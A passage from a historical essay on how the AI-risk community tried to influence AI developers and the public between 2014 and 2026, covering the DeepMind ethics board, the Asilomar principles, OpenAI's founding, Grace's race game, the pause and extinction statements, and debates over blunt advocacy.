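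The critic also feared that scoring people on their records would encourage cascades. Some people report the figure their own reasoning suggests, while others first adjust it towards the opinions of people they respect. The adjusted figures will usually look more sensible, so those who give them will earn better records and more deference. Others would then defer to people who were themselves deferring, and readers would count the same opinion several times. Speakers can avoid this by giving both figures. A researcher might say that her own arguments suggest a 60% risk, but that she would act on 30% because several people she trusts disagree.

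## 2014–2022: private work with developers and the reluctance to call for a slowdown

By 2014 some people who feared AGI could argue with developers as insiders. Tallinn and Thiel had invested in DeepMind, and over the next few years people who shared their fears drafted principles with the heads of AI laboratories and founded a laboratory of their own. They did most of this in private. Few of them publicly asked developers to slow down, and in 2022 several writers demanded to know why.

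### What Google promised DeepMind

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for a reported £400 million. According to the Guardian's *Whatever happened to the DeepMind AI ethics board Google promised?*, Google agreed as part of the deal to set up an ethics and safety board to keep anyone from abusing the technology. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, later said that Google had also agreed to keep the technology out of military and intelligence work. Google accepted these limits, which went further than anything a petition or conference had won, because the people asking for them owned a company it wanted to buy.

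Outsiders could not tell whether the limits worked. Three years after the sale, Google had not disclosed who sat on the board or whether it had met. According to Futurism, which summarised a report in The Economist's magazine 1843, Hassabis and his original team controlled an ethics board that was meant to oversee any AGI they built. This arrangement would protect the public from Google only while Hassabis wanted it to, and would not protect the public from him. He and his colleagues had also given up their best source of leverage by selling the company. They spent years negotiating for more independence, but the Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had ended the talks without granting it.

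The investors were not an obvious source of pressure for caution either. *DeepMind and Google*, a report in 1843 magazine, says that Thiel put in £1.4 million of the £2 million DeepMind initially raised. But he had told the Singularity Summit in 2009 that his biggest fear was that the singularity would take too long to arrive, not that robots would rise up.

### The conferences at Puerto Rico and Asilomar

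In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn had helped to found the year before, hosted AI researchers and their critics for a long weekend in San Juan. According to the institute's account, *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), the organisers kept journalists out and promised not to share anyone's statements without permission, so that people would speak candidly. They did not announce the conference until it was over. *Slides online from The Future of AI*, a LessWrong post, lists among the participants Elon Musk, all three founders of DeepMind, and established academics such as Margaret Boden and Thomas Dietterich.

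Afterwards, many of them signed an open letter recommending more research on how to make AI "robust and beneficial", with a list of suggested projects. Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015) reported in *The Future of Artificial Intelligence* that leaders from universities and companies had signed. Within two weeks, Musk gave the institute $10 million for research, and that summer it awarded about $7 million to 37 projects.

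Armstrong had once said that getting AGI researchers to admit there might be a safety problem was more than 90% of the battle. By that standard, the conference nearly succeeded. But the letter's signatories agreed only on a message and a research agenda. The drafters wrote about avoiding "pitfalls" and did not mention extinction, and no signatory promised to stop or postpone anything. Developers could sign without changing their work, which helps to explain why so many did.

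The institute went a little further in January 2017 at Asilomar, the site of the 1975 conference on recombinant DNA. Participants discussed a draft list of principles for AI, and the organisers kept only the 23 that at least 90% of participants supported, a stricter threshold than the 80% rule on Yudkowsky's 1999 mailing list. In two of these principles, the signatories called for teams developing AI to cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety, and for strict controls on AI that can improve itself. The signatories included Hassabis and Sam Altman, who by then was leading OpenAI with Musk.

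The principle about cutting corners is a very weak form of shared restraint. Nobody defined what counted as cutting corners, appointed anyone to check for it or set a penalty. The 90% rule made this almost inevitable, because a principle that limited people's work needed the votes of those same people. In 1975 the biologists had agreed on specific precautions for particular types of experiment, and the US government soon made their guidelines a condition of its research grants. California's legislature endorsed the AI principles in 2018, but its resolution imposed no duties on developers.

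### OpenAI as a way to influence developers

Altman had other plans for influencing Google. He ran Y Combinator, a firm that invests in start-ups, and in March 2015 he had publicly written that governments should regulate superhuman AI. On 25 May he told Musk he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If so, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". The message appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, which collects emails released by OpenAI and through Musk's later lawsuit.

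Altman's reasoning resembled Yudkowsky's 2008 case for a local strategy, but Yudkowsky had put off building an AGI until he knew how to make it Friendly. Altman and Musk proposed to start without knowing this and to work on safety as they went.

Musk and Altman were at least as worried about who would own AGI as about losing control of it. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* quotes a complaint about DeepMind's "one mind to rule the world philosophy". Two other OpenAI founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, recalled that Musk feared Hassabis might create an "AGI dictatorship". Hibbard had feared the same thing in 2003, but he wanted voters to prevent it, while Musk and Altman wanted a competitor to do so.

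They did consider asking for regulation. In June Altman suggested releasing a "regulation letter" once the laboratory was under way. He could then say that the work had made him think about what constraints the world needed, and he expected more people to support the letter by then. He was happy to leave Musk's name off. Internal Tech Emails' *Sam Altman emails Elon Musk* reproduces the exchange, including Musk's reply, "Agree on all". The plan made some sense, since legislators may listen more closely to someone who builds AI. But people who build AI also acquire employees, backers and rivals, who all give them reasons to want milder rules.

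The founders planned one internal safeguard. In a 20 November email that OpenAI has since published, Altman told Musk that the bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity. Researchers' employment contracts would refer to this rule. The rule would cover release but not development, and the board would be judging its own laboratory's work.

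OpenAI's founders announced it as a non-profit on 11 December 2015. Their statement, reproduced in *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015), said AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". The copy now on OpenAI's own site omits the word "safely". MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) named Thiel among the backers, so he had now helped fund both DeepMind and the laboratory meant to restrain it. Altman warned his colleagues that DeepMind was about to try to kill the project by making all of OpenAI's recruits "massive counteroffers".

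### "OpenAI makes humanity less safe"

In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million, its largest grant at the time, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. Soon afterwards Benquo, a long-standing LessWrong member, argued in *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* that OpenAI increased the danger to humanity whether or not its research led towards superintelligence.

If OpenAI's research did lead towards superintelligence, Benquo wrote, DeepMind had lost the lead that would have allowed it to stop and check its work. Each laboratory would trust itself more than the other. When one saw its rival hurrying, it would hurry too, for fear that the rival was about to destroy the world, even if both would have preferred to wait. By publishing its results, OpenAI would also help competitors who cared less about safety than either laboratory. If its research did not lead towards superintelligence, which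 Benquo thought more likely, OpenAI was drawing money, talent and Karnofsky's time away from people working on the real problem. The grant was bigger than Open Philanthropy's recent grants to MIRI and three other safety organisations combined.

Benquo said he had discussed OpenAI with many people in the community and found none who would defend the original idea as their own opinion. Several commenters then defended parts of it. One argued that OpenAI was meant to keep Google, or any government, from using a monopoly to dominate everyone else, and that critics were wrong to think its purpose was to make AI friendly. He wished its founders had chosen another country, since nearly all the leading developers were in one small region of California. Another commenter, who was undecided, listed several arguments for openness: more people can find mistakes in a published design, rivals have less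 reason to sabotage or spy on a team that hides nothing, and if a race is unavoidable, it is better for everyone in it to have the best methods of control.

The objection to this was that giving away a technology makes it the minimum that every other country must match. Participants then argued over whether AI would help attackers or defenders more, as LessWrong members had in 2012 when they discussed releasing an AGI to everyone. Neither side had any evidence about AI in particular. One expected AI to be good at spotting attacks early, and the other pointed out that defenders have to watch every direction while an attacker needs only one.

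Some commenters hoped that cautious people could steer OpenAI from within. Paul Christiano already worked there, and one commenter suggested that more researchers like him might help. People at OpenAI had told this commenter that they were less committed to publishing everything than the name implied. Benquo thought insiders had some chance of success, but only if everyone openly acknowledged that OpenAI's original mission had not made AI safer. Another reader guessed that Musk had founded OpenAI so that he could stop it when real danger appeared.

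Benquo's account of a race has proved more accurate than his guess that the research was mostly irrelevant. OpenAI's language models became the most influential in the world. A group led by Amodei left at the end of 2020, partly over safety, and founded Anthropic, which gave DeepMind and OpenAI another close competitor. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google's managers declared a "code red" and rushed to release a chatbot. Musk could not have stopped any of this because he had left OpenAI's board in 2018. Karnofsky left it in 2021. It is harder to say how much sooner AGI will arrive because of OpenAI. Google's own researchers had published the transformer, and someone else might have scaled it up a year or two later. No single company has a monopoly on advanced AI, which is one thing OpenAI's founders wanted.

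The discussion also showed why many members avoided confronting developers. One commenter knew a machine-learning researcher who worried less about superintelligence than about "getting murdered by rationalists". An anonymous programmer then claimed that LessWrong users had sent him death threats, and that someone at a meeting had promised to hunt him down if his AGI project advanced too far. Gwern asked for names and evidence, but the programmer refused to give them, so nobody could check the story. Benquo had already argued that violence would make humanity even less safe, because a race among frightened people would be worse than an ordinary race.

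### Looking for a common message

That same year, a few members tried to organise a public message but got very little support. Will Pearson, posting on LessWrong as whpearson, asked what the AGI risk community should look like. He suggested that members help one another reach positions of influence, and that someone set up an organisation to track progress towards AGI without favouring any particular solution. It might publish something like the Doomsday Clock, which atomic scientists use to show how close they think the world is to catastrophe. One reader worried that almost nobody in the community was both qualified for government jobs that might matter and willing to move to Washington. Another thought the guest list at Asilomar already showed what the community looked like. Pearson answered that he wanted more talks on how to delay an arms race.

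On 21 May, whpearson (2017), in *On-line google hangout on approaches to communication around agi risk*, pointed out that various charities worked on the theory of safe AI and on clear thinking, but none had the job of making and testing a "coherent communication strategy" to postpone dangerous AI. He invited readers to an online meeting six days later. The meeting failed. He admitted that he had not organised it well, and one person who had meant to come forgot to put it in his calendar. One failed meeting is weak evidence about whether the idea was good, but the post drew only seven comments, including Pearson's own.

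Lee Sharkey proposed a smaller change that October. In *An intervention to shape policy dialogue, communication, and AI research norms* (2017), he argued that community members often used language that made sceptics hostile, and he recommended speaking less of "AI risk" and more of "AI accidents". Each writer could adopt this change alone, without meetings. Amodei, Christiano and several colleagues had already presented safety as a matter of preventing accidents in machine learning in a 2016 paper. Engineers accept that preventing accidents is part of their job, whereas someone who hears that their work may end the world is likely to feel accused. The drawback is that "accident" suggests something people can learn from and carry on after, as they usually do, which a hard takeoff would not allow.

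Meanwhile, much of the discussion of strategy had become private. In January 2019 Wei Dai asked on LessWrong why so many conversations about AI safety were taking place in private Google Docs. In May he observed that many safety researchers had stopped looking for a complete solution and hoped for partial ones that would buy time for global coordination, or that would work only if the world was better coordinated than it was. He asked who was working out how to achieve that coordination, and where they were discussing it. Members had offered reasons for privacy since 2011, including what Bostrom called information hazards. Shared documents also let strategists get informed comments without having to argue with strangers. However, Wei Dai was among the community's best-informed members, and if he could not find the discussion, newcomers were unlikely to find it and correct its mistakes.

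### The challenge of April 2022

The LessWrong member lc compared AGI with Iran's nuclear programme. Israel builds missile defences, but it also delays the programme through sanctions and sabotage and by persuading scientists to leave. Iran may eventually succeed, but nobody in Israel thinks this makes delay pointless, since people get to live for each extra year it buys. Many people on LessWrong thought AGI would be far worse than an Iranian bomb and doubted that anyone could make it safe in time. lc could not understand why they did not spend their days persuading DeepMind researchers to stop. He had heard that the subject was "quasi-taboo".

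lc described trying this himself. EleutherAI, a volunteer group that reproduced large language models and released them to the public, had published a technique that he thought would speed up AI. He went to the group's chat server, said so, and argued politely with its members for about an hour. Some conceded that publishing the technique had been a mistake, and a few admitted to a perhaps unhealthy interest in putting out impressive work. The group later did more safety research. lc suspected he had helped but couldn't be sure, and he asked someone to found an organisation that could test such conversations properly.

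He accepted a commenter's point that his experiment was an easy case, because most of EleutherAI's members already agreed that AGI was dangerous and most people at DeepMind did not. Other readers warned that accusing researchers of hastening the apocalypse would make them ignore better arguments later. Another objection was that if persuasion worked only on people who cared about safety, each success would leave DeepMind slightly more reckless, or hand the lead to Meta, whose researchers seemed to care less. lc replied that people who speed up AGI do harm even if they care about safety. He also thought that researchers who were persuaded but kept their jobs might still push their employer towards caution.

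For years, one commenter had opposed public calls for a ban because of a comparison with climate change. Governments struggle to limit fossil fuels even though climatologists agree about the danger. With AGI, he reasoned, the only recognised experts worked in the industry, as if petroleum engineers were the only people who understood the climate. He therefore thought the community had to persuade the industry first and avoid antagonising it. He changed his mind partly because he now expected AGI around 2030 instead of 2040, which left less time for slow persuasion.

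### Alexander's objections

In August 2022 Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist whose blog Astral Codex Ten had many readers in the community, opened an essay by jokingly imagining oil companies and environmental activists as one happy "fossil fuel community". Exxon would do fossil fuel capabilities, Greenpeace would do fossil fuel safety, and they would all go to the same parties. He wrote that AI really did work this way, since two of the biggest safety teams belonged to DeepMind and OpenAI. He asked whether the safety side should become more hostile, by frowning on friends who advanced AI or by campaigning for rules that might hamper the industry, as regulation had hampered nuclear power in the United States. The Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2022) carried the essay the next day.

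Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, summarised reasons for hesitating to campaign for a slowdown. A campaign would mostly slow American companies, and within America mostly discourage the careful ones, so more reckless developers would win. Avoiding that would require coordinating with the whole world, including large and frightening countries. A campaign would also betray friends inside the companies, whose goodwill helped ensure that the companies took safety seriously.

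Katja Grace, who ran AI Impacts, a research group that surveyed AI experts about the future, published her answer that December and mocked the community's priorities. In her telling, its members had spent a decade and a half trying to design a godlike machine of perfect goodness. When that proved too hard, somebody suggested trying to stop people from building the dangerous kind, and the others replied that they weren't delusional. Grace tentatively guessed that slowing AI was worth trying, though she did not claim to know it would work. She also objected to a double standard in which members were enthusiastic about enormous technical problems but resigned about political ones.

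### Grace's answers

Grace argued, against people who thought restraint was futile, that societies give up or delay valuable technologies all the time. From the 1970s until the 2000s, American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year. Hardly any country pursues human cloning or the genetic modification of babies, though no global authority forbids them. These examples refute the claim that nobody can hold back a profitable technology, but they are weaker evidence about AGI, because cloning does not earn billions within a few years or win wars.

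Yudkowsky had argued that even if DeepMind and Anthropic held back, Facebook would destroy the world a year or so later. Grace thought people who reasoned like this were treating a short delay as no delay at all. One extra year gives humanity eight billion more person-years, and only a tiny fraction of them has to go towards solving the problem. Governments and public opinion also change in that time, as public opinion did within weeks in early 2020. But a delay helps only if people use it well. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, objected that computers would keep improving during a pause, so progress could jump suddenly afterwards. Yudkowsky had made a similar argument against bans in 2001. Grace acknowledged that faster progress now might be safer for such reasons, and said she knew of no analysis that settled the matter.

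Her answer about races was the most original. She began with two players who each decide whether to build. A player loses one unit by building, and anyone who builds alone takes ten units from the other. In this game, each player should build regardless of what the other does. She then added a 50% chance that, if anybody builds, both players lose ten units in a catastrophe. A player who builds alone now loses one unit on average, but loses nothing if neither builds. If the other player builds, a player loses six units on average by also building and ten by refraining. Each should therefore match the other's choice, and two players who trust each other can both safely refrain.

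With Grace's payoffs, building is always best if the chance of catastrophe is below 45%, and never best if it is above 90%. She noted that extinction would be a far greater loss than ten units. If the loss is 100, building alone stops being worthwhile once the chance passes about 8%. The median researcher in surveys put the chance that AI would destroy humanity at 5% to 10%, so whether there was a race would depend on small differences of opinion. But the 90% limit stays the same, because a player who is sure that the other will build faces the catastrophe anyway. He may as well compete for the prize, unless a second project adds to the danger. People who want to prevent a race therefore have to convince each side that the other will stop, not just that AI is dangerous.

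Grace also built a model in which players divide their effort between safety and speed. In one example, the opponent puts everything into speed, and an unsafe AGI has only a 7% chance of killing everyone and a 7% chance of leaving the world stuck with something mediocre. The opponent is also slightly more likely to waste a good outcome. The player does best to spend everything on safety and lose the race, even though these figures seem to favor racing, because half of the player's safety work also benefits the opponent. By a rough calculation from her figures, racing achieves about 86% of the value of the best possible future, and losing while spending everything on safety achieves about 90%. Grace did not think the model was very good, but it shows that the argument for racing depends on numerical estimates, which the people who made that argument seldom supplied.

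Grace rejected the idea that a campaign for caution would betray AI researchers. She argued that most of them didn't want to destroy the world, and that asking them to slow down wouldn't violate their rights, since they had no right to endanger it. If safety advocates feared that companies would punish them, they should say so and stop calling their own side disloyal. She also questioned who "we" referred to. Even if the safety community had to stay on good terms with the companies, billions of other people did not, and some of them could campaign instead. Her reply works well against the charge of betrayal but less well against the fear of punishment, because an executive who is angry about a new law may not care which critics asked for it.

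Some people feared that ignorant officials would write bad rules. Grace answered that even clumsy rules would slow AI development, because obstructing a project takes far less understanding than running one. Her answer avoids Yudkowsky's 2003 challenge to Hibbard, since officials who only want delay don't need to recognise a safe design. But her argument doesn't help if the rules slow careful developers more than careless ones.

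She also doubted that the public was hard to convince. She had discussed AI with taxi drivers, her therapist and a shop's make-up artist, and most seemed to find the worry reasonable. She guessed that persuading the ten most important leaders of AI laboratories would be enough to slow development considerably. The histories of OpenAI and DeepMind count against that guess. Altman and Musk believed that AI could endanger humanity before they founded OpenAI, and Legg had called it the century's greatest risk while building DeepMind. Each of them thought that somebody else would build AGI if he didn't, and Grace's own game shows why a person who believes that will keep building it.

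### Whether anyone had discouraged coordination

Grace agreed with lc that there had been something like a taboo, but said she had seen only one corner of a large community. Her commenters disagreed about this too. Andrew Critch, who had left MIRI for a university in about 2017, said he had spent years pointing out that ordinary people easily understand the danger. He said that even suggesting the community work with outsiders had felt "fraught". He had once written that AI companies could show worrying new abilities to influential outsiders, who would then help with regulation. Someone replied by asking why governments would act when they had not even banned experiments that make viruses more dangerous, and readers voted that reply up to 139 points.

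Oliver Habryka, who ran LessWrong, denied that anyone had discouraged such ideas. He said people proposed coordination all the time, and that Critch's own post had earned about 100 points. Even Yudkowsky had apparently long wanted to protect DeepMind's lead, which meant relying on outsiders. Habryka was wary of outsiders because many of them start building AI once they are convinced. He had become warier after governments handled the pandemic badly and Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire who funded AI safety, turned out to have been stealing billions from his customers. Critch accepted that Habryka honestly saw it this way, but said he had heard people call those who worked on AI governance "delusional".

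Neither Critch nor Habryka could prove his case with votes, because an objection can be popular without amounting to a prohibition. Critch was describing how members reacted to a proposal, while Habryka was describing whether they were free to make it. Members had been proposing bans since 2003, but most of those with money and influence had used these resources for research and private relationships with developers. lc's readers were just as divided. One had discussed public outreach with colleagues for five years and saw no taboo, while another felt a vague inhibition whenever he thought about it.

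Another commenter agreed with Habryka and cited OpenAI as an example of what happens when outsiders accept the argument for concern without the habits of thought that should go with it. He found it hard to imagine most members of the community making that mistake. Yet Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million, and several of the community's best safety researchers had gone to work there.

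## 2023–2026: joint statements, plain speaking and rival public campaigns

In December 2022, Grace still had to argue that slowing AI was worth considering. Three months later, just after OpenAI released GPT-4, thousands of people signed a public letter asking developers to stop training more powerful models. Two more joint statements had appeared by October 2025. Members of the community now had common messages to sign, but they disagreed about how bluntly to speak, and the campaigns that formed around the statements made different demands.

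### A letter asking for a pause

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable, and governments were to impose one if the laboratories did not quickly agree. Developers and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety rules. According to the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), its staff drafted the letter with advice from the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and from the heads of several non-profits. More than 1,800 chief executives and 1,500 professors signed within days, and the total number of signatures later passed 31,000.

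The drafters quoted OpenAI's recent statement that the most advanced projects might at some point need to limit how fast they increased their computing power, and replied, "That point is now." The institute guessed that the companies would like to pause but felt pressure from competitors, so a joint promise would free each of them to do it. As in Grace's game, this depended on trust, which the institute had no way to create. The pause would also restrain only developers who had already matched GPT-4, while others could spend the six months catching up. The institute thought six months was too short for that, but admitted it was also too short for much of what the signatories wanted. No major laboratory announced a pause, and Musk, who had signed, was already setting up his own AI company, xAI.

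The letter raised the risks of propaganda, lost jobs and loss of control over civilisation, so people with quite different fears could sign it. It did not define "more powerful than GPT-4", though the institute later suggested measuring a system's power by the computation used to train it. Some signatories later qualified their support. Pranksters added false names when the letter leaked early, which embarrassed the institute and made the list of signatories easier to dismiss.

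People at both ends of the debate rejected the letter. Yudkowsky refused to sign because it asked for too little, and called in Time magazine for an indefinite worldwide halt. The linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and their co-authors had written the first paper cited in the letter's footnotes, which was about the harms of language models. They publicly objected that the signatories worried about imaginary future minds while companies were already exploiting workers and spreading discrimination.

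The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz also declined to sign, but was at first pleased that the letter existed. In *New statement calls for not building superintelligence* (2025), he called this a mistake, because opponents had spent years using the letter to mock anyone who worried about advanced AI, as though they all wanted an immediate pause. This is a milder form of the problem that Bostrom and colleagues described in 2013, since one organisation could issue the demand by itself and people who had never agreed to it had to answer for it.

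### One sentence about extinction

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published its 22-word *Statement on AI Risk*. The signatories said that the world should treat the danger of extinction from AI as "a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war, but they did not call for any specific action.

The organisers wanted to create common knowledge, meaning that everybody knows something and knows that everybody else knows it. A researcher who privately fears extinction may keep quiet because she expects her colleagues to laugh. A public list of colleagues who share her fear shows her that they won't, even if it gives her no new evidence about AI.

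The extinction statement committed nobody to a policy, so it attracted people who would never have signed the pause letter. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) named Altman of OpenAI, Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Amodei of Anthropic among the signatories, along with professors from Chinese universities and Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks had helped make the technology possible. Meta's leaders did not sign. The organisers confirmed each name by email or in person, which avoided the false signatures that had appeared on the pause letter.

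The drawback was that a developer could sign the statement and start a larger training run the next day. The Irish Times' *Mitigating risk of ‘extinction’ from AI technology should be ‘global priority’* (2023) noted that the signatories had not said what might become extinct. The Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) raised the suspicion that the warning was a marketing ploy, since saying a product could end the world makes it sound powerful. That might explain why an executive would sign, but not why Hinton did, as he had just left Google to speak freely about the danger.

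The statement seems to have been most useful to people who had to persuade officials. One reader of *Statement on AI Extinction*, the organisers' LessWrong announcement, reported showing the statement in nearly every talk to governments, businesses and charities. Mowshowitz considered it much better than the pause letter. He suggested asking the signatories to reaffirm it, because he thought many of their positions on the subject had since become worse.

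### A call to prohibit superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute tried again on 22 October 2025 with its *Statement on Superintelligence* (Bloomberg Government, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). Its signatories called for a prohibition on developing AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could do this safely and "strong public buy-in".

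This time people from well outside AI signed, including Donald Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, a retired chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, evangelical leaders and the Duke and Duchess of Sussex. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. Some researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed too, but the three chief executives who had signed the 2023 sentence did not. The number of signatures is uncertain because the institute's two websites have shown different totals, 71,390 and 134,015.

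The institute also commissioned a poll, in which 64% of Americans agreed that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable. Only 5% supported the current lack of regulation. According to *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the institute's president, Max Tegmark, concluded that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". The poll does not support this, because people who oppose the current lack of regulation, or have no opinion of it, may still want their country to develop superintelligence first.

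The signatories disagreed about what they had signed. Russell said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Dean Ball, a policy writer who had worked on AI in Trump's White House, objected to this vagueness. He argued that any working version of the policy would require a powerful global authority and would not feel nice to sign. He also could not see how existing research could continue if developers had to prove safety first.

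In reply, Scott Alexander defended stating a goal before working out the details, since people can design a policy once they know that enough others want one. Tegmark said that campaigners had rightly demanded an end to child labour before anyone defined "child" or "labour". Ball countered that child labour laws are far easier to enforce. He was right, and the comparison has another weakness. A legislature that sets the working age a year too low can raise it later, but a ban that defines superintelligence slightly too narrowly might allow the one system it was meant to prevent.

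In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which showed what a definition might involve. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the House version would stop companies from training, modifying or fine-tuning any system trained with at least 10^25 operations until a new federal department had hired its staff and written safety rules. People who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years. Developers had passed that threshold years earlier with systems nobody considered superintelligent. The bill therefore supports Ball's prediction that an enforceable rule would cover much more than the statement suggested, though other drafters might write a narrower one.

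Some signatories wanted the statement to cover AGI too. One argued that no developer can build AGI and be sure of not building superintelligence, because anyone who has a machine as capable as a person can run it faster or make thousands of copies. Another replied that there was not yet enough agreement to demand an end to AGI, and that the statement was meant to establish what people did agree on.

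### "Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy"

Joint statements show only what their signatories are willing to say publicly. In autumn 2023, many safety researchers publicly endorsed "responsible scaling policies", under which a company keeps building larger models but promises to strengthen its safeguards, and if necessary pause, when tests reveal dangerous abilities. Connor Leahy, a co-founder of EleutherAI who was then running the AI company Conjecture, believed that many of these researchers actually wanted all progress towards AGI to stop.

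In the essay *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*, Leahy and his co-author Gabe described an argument they said they heard constantly. People told them that stopping would be best but was impossible, and that anyone who asked for it would lose the credibility needed to win smaller measures. These people therefore thought it wise to keep quiet about stopping, without ever saying anything false. Leahy and Gabe called this lying, because it predictably leads others to believe something untrue.

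They also thought it defeated its own purpose. When they asked politicians to stop AGI, the politicians answered that most safety experts disagreed, because the experts who agreed with them had publicly endorsed only the scaling policies. Amodei had used Anthropic's policy to portray a moratorium as the most extreme version of an extreme view. If 12 of 20 experts privately want a stop but ten of those 12 publicly recommend only safety tests, an official hears two people asking for a stop and reasonably takes them for a fringe. The other ten see how officials treat those two and feel they were right to keep quiet. Yudkowsky had described the same trap among his institute's donors in 2009.

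One commenter gave an example from a Senate hearing in May 2023. Senator Richard Blumenthal mentioned Altman's old statement that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence, then turned to jobs, and Altman talked about jobs too. When the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, another witness, pointed out that Altman had not named his worst fear, Altman said it was that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world". Two weeks later he signed the one-sentence statement about extinction. His testimony may have been entirely true, but a senator who had heard nothing else would have underestimated his concern.

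Leahy and Gabe wanted safety organisations to announce together that development would stop in a sane world, and that there was more than a 10% chance everyone would die if it continued. They then wanted laboratory staff and executives who agreed to say the same. But several readers doubted that most of these people agreed. One worried that such a standard would lead to accusations that "genuine disagreement is secret dishonesty". A researcher can put the risk at 10% and still oppose a halt because she expects AGI to save a great many lives or thinks a halt would not make AGI safer.

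Other readers defended asking for less than the ideal. Someone who wants a $20 minimum wage may campaign for $15 because it can pass, and this is dishonest only if he hides his preference for $20. An experienced animal campaigner added that no social movement he knew of would have got far without compromise or people working inside the system. A reader answered that AI was different because AI campaigners were asking people to save their own lives rather than help others. The animal campaigner replied that the size of the stakes does not show which strategy will work. This seems right, since people often ignore threats to their own lives.

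Leahy and Gabe had singled out Paul Christiano, who helped to develop the scaling policies, for "the loudest silence". Christiano published his view on the day their essay appeared. He thought a long, well-enforced global pause, including a halt to some chip production, would reduce the risk significantly if the world were united behind it. But he did not think the world was united, and he warned that a pause in the West alone might make things worse. Chips could accumulate and fuel a later burst of progress, and developers could move to countries with weaker rules. He also thought that governments that shared his estimate of the risk should already be imposing safety requirements, which would often slow companies down.

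Christiano's statement answers the accusation better than an argument about the meaning of "lying" would, because officials could learn from it both what he would want in a better world and what he recommended in this one. The statement also suggests that Leahy and Gabe were partly right, since many people who had heard his case for scaling policies did not know that he saw so much merit in a global pause.

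### Speaking bluntly and the risk of crying wolf

Other members thought the public was already too alarmed. A few months before Leahy and Gabe's essay, a researcher who expected dangerous AI to take perhaps 15 to 40 years warned that the campaign might have succeeded too soon. Newspapers were giving the impression that extinction was imminent. If the late 2020s brought useful products and ordinary harms but no catastrophe, the politicians who had spoken up would look foolish and be hardest to persuade again just as the real danger approached. He advised campaigners to say plainly that nobody knew the date, and to stay on good terms with critics of AI's present harms, who would look right in the meantime.

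A reader answered that nobody would think the warnings silly because AI would keep doing impressive things. Another replied that impressive machines would discredit the warnings if they seemed harmless. So far the first reader has been closer to the truth, because capabilities have grown quickly and the incidents of 2026 frightened many people. But anyone who names a date still risks being discredited if it passes without disaster. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warned that superintelligence could kill everyone "by the end of the decade".

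MIRI chose to speak as bluntly as possible. It had spent two decades hoping that a small group could make AI safe, but in early 2024 it shifted its priorities from technical research to public persuasion. Its new aim, set out in *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*, was to convince the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide, at least until someone knew how to build superintelligence safely. Yudkowsky had rejected this kind of relinquishment in 2001. In the meantime, MIRI asked governments and laboratories for an "off-switch", meaning agreements and controls on computing power that would let them halt development later.

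MIRI gave three reasons for ignoring advice to be more diplomatic. First, many organisations were already making pragmatic compromises, even though many of their staff privately agreed with MIRI, which left room for a group that said everything it believed. Second, audiences had grown numb to political manoeuvring and could tell when someone was manipulating them. Third, legislators would pass strong enough laws only if they understood that the alternative was death, including their own children's. MIRI accepted that some people might stop inviting it to meetings.

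The first of these reasons is an argument for a division of labour, in which one group is blunt because others are not, so it would lose its force if everybody took MIRI's advice. The third depends on MIRI being right that nothing less than a shutdown will work. MIRI said flatly that misaligned superhuman systems would kill everyone, and a legislator who later met equally well-informed researchers who put the risk at 5% or 20% might feel misled, however sincere MIRI had been. MIRI's candour also left some questions unanswered. One reader asked what MIRI wanted the extra time for, and another noted that developers would keep inventing more efficient methods if governments only limited the size of training runs.

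MIRI preferred to reach officials, their advisers and the public through interviews, articles and a short book, published in September 2025 as *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It decided not to organise protests, build frightening demonstrations or promote Yudkowsky personally. In 2010 multifoliaterose had complained that Yudkowsky's remarks were driving away potential supporters. By 2024 MIRI hoped to find another main spokesperson, though mostly because Yudkowsky had limited time and energy.

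### What the campaigns demand

In the autumn of 2026, the organiser Dony Christie held a picnic in a San Francisco park he chose because it lay between the offices of Anthropic and OpenAI. Marketplace's *Only in San Francisco* (2026) describes a couple of dozen guests arguing there. They divided in much the same way as the larger campaigns do. A software researcher called safety an engineering problem, though she also favoured international cooperation to slow the race. A man who had spent more than a month protesting outside OpenAI strongly disagreed and wanted all advanced development to stop. A third guest wanted strict regulation, with companies as liable as people who keep dangerous animals.

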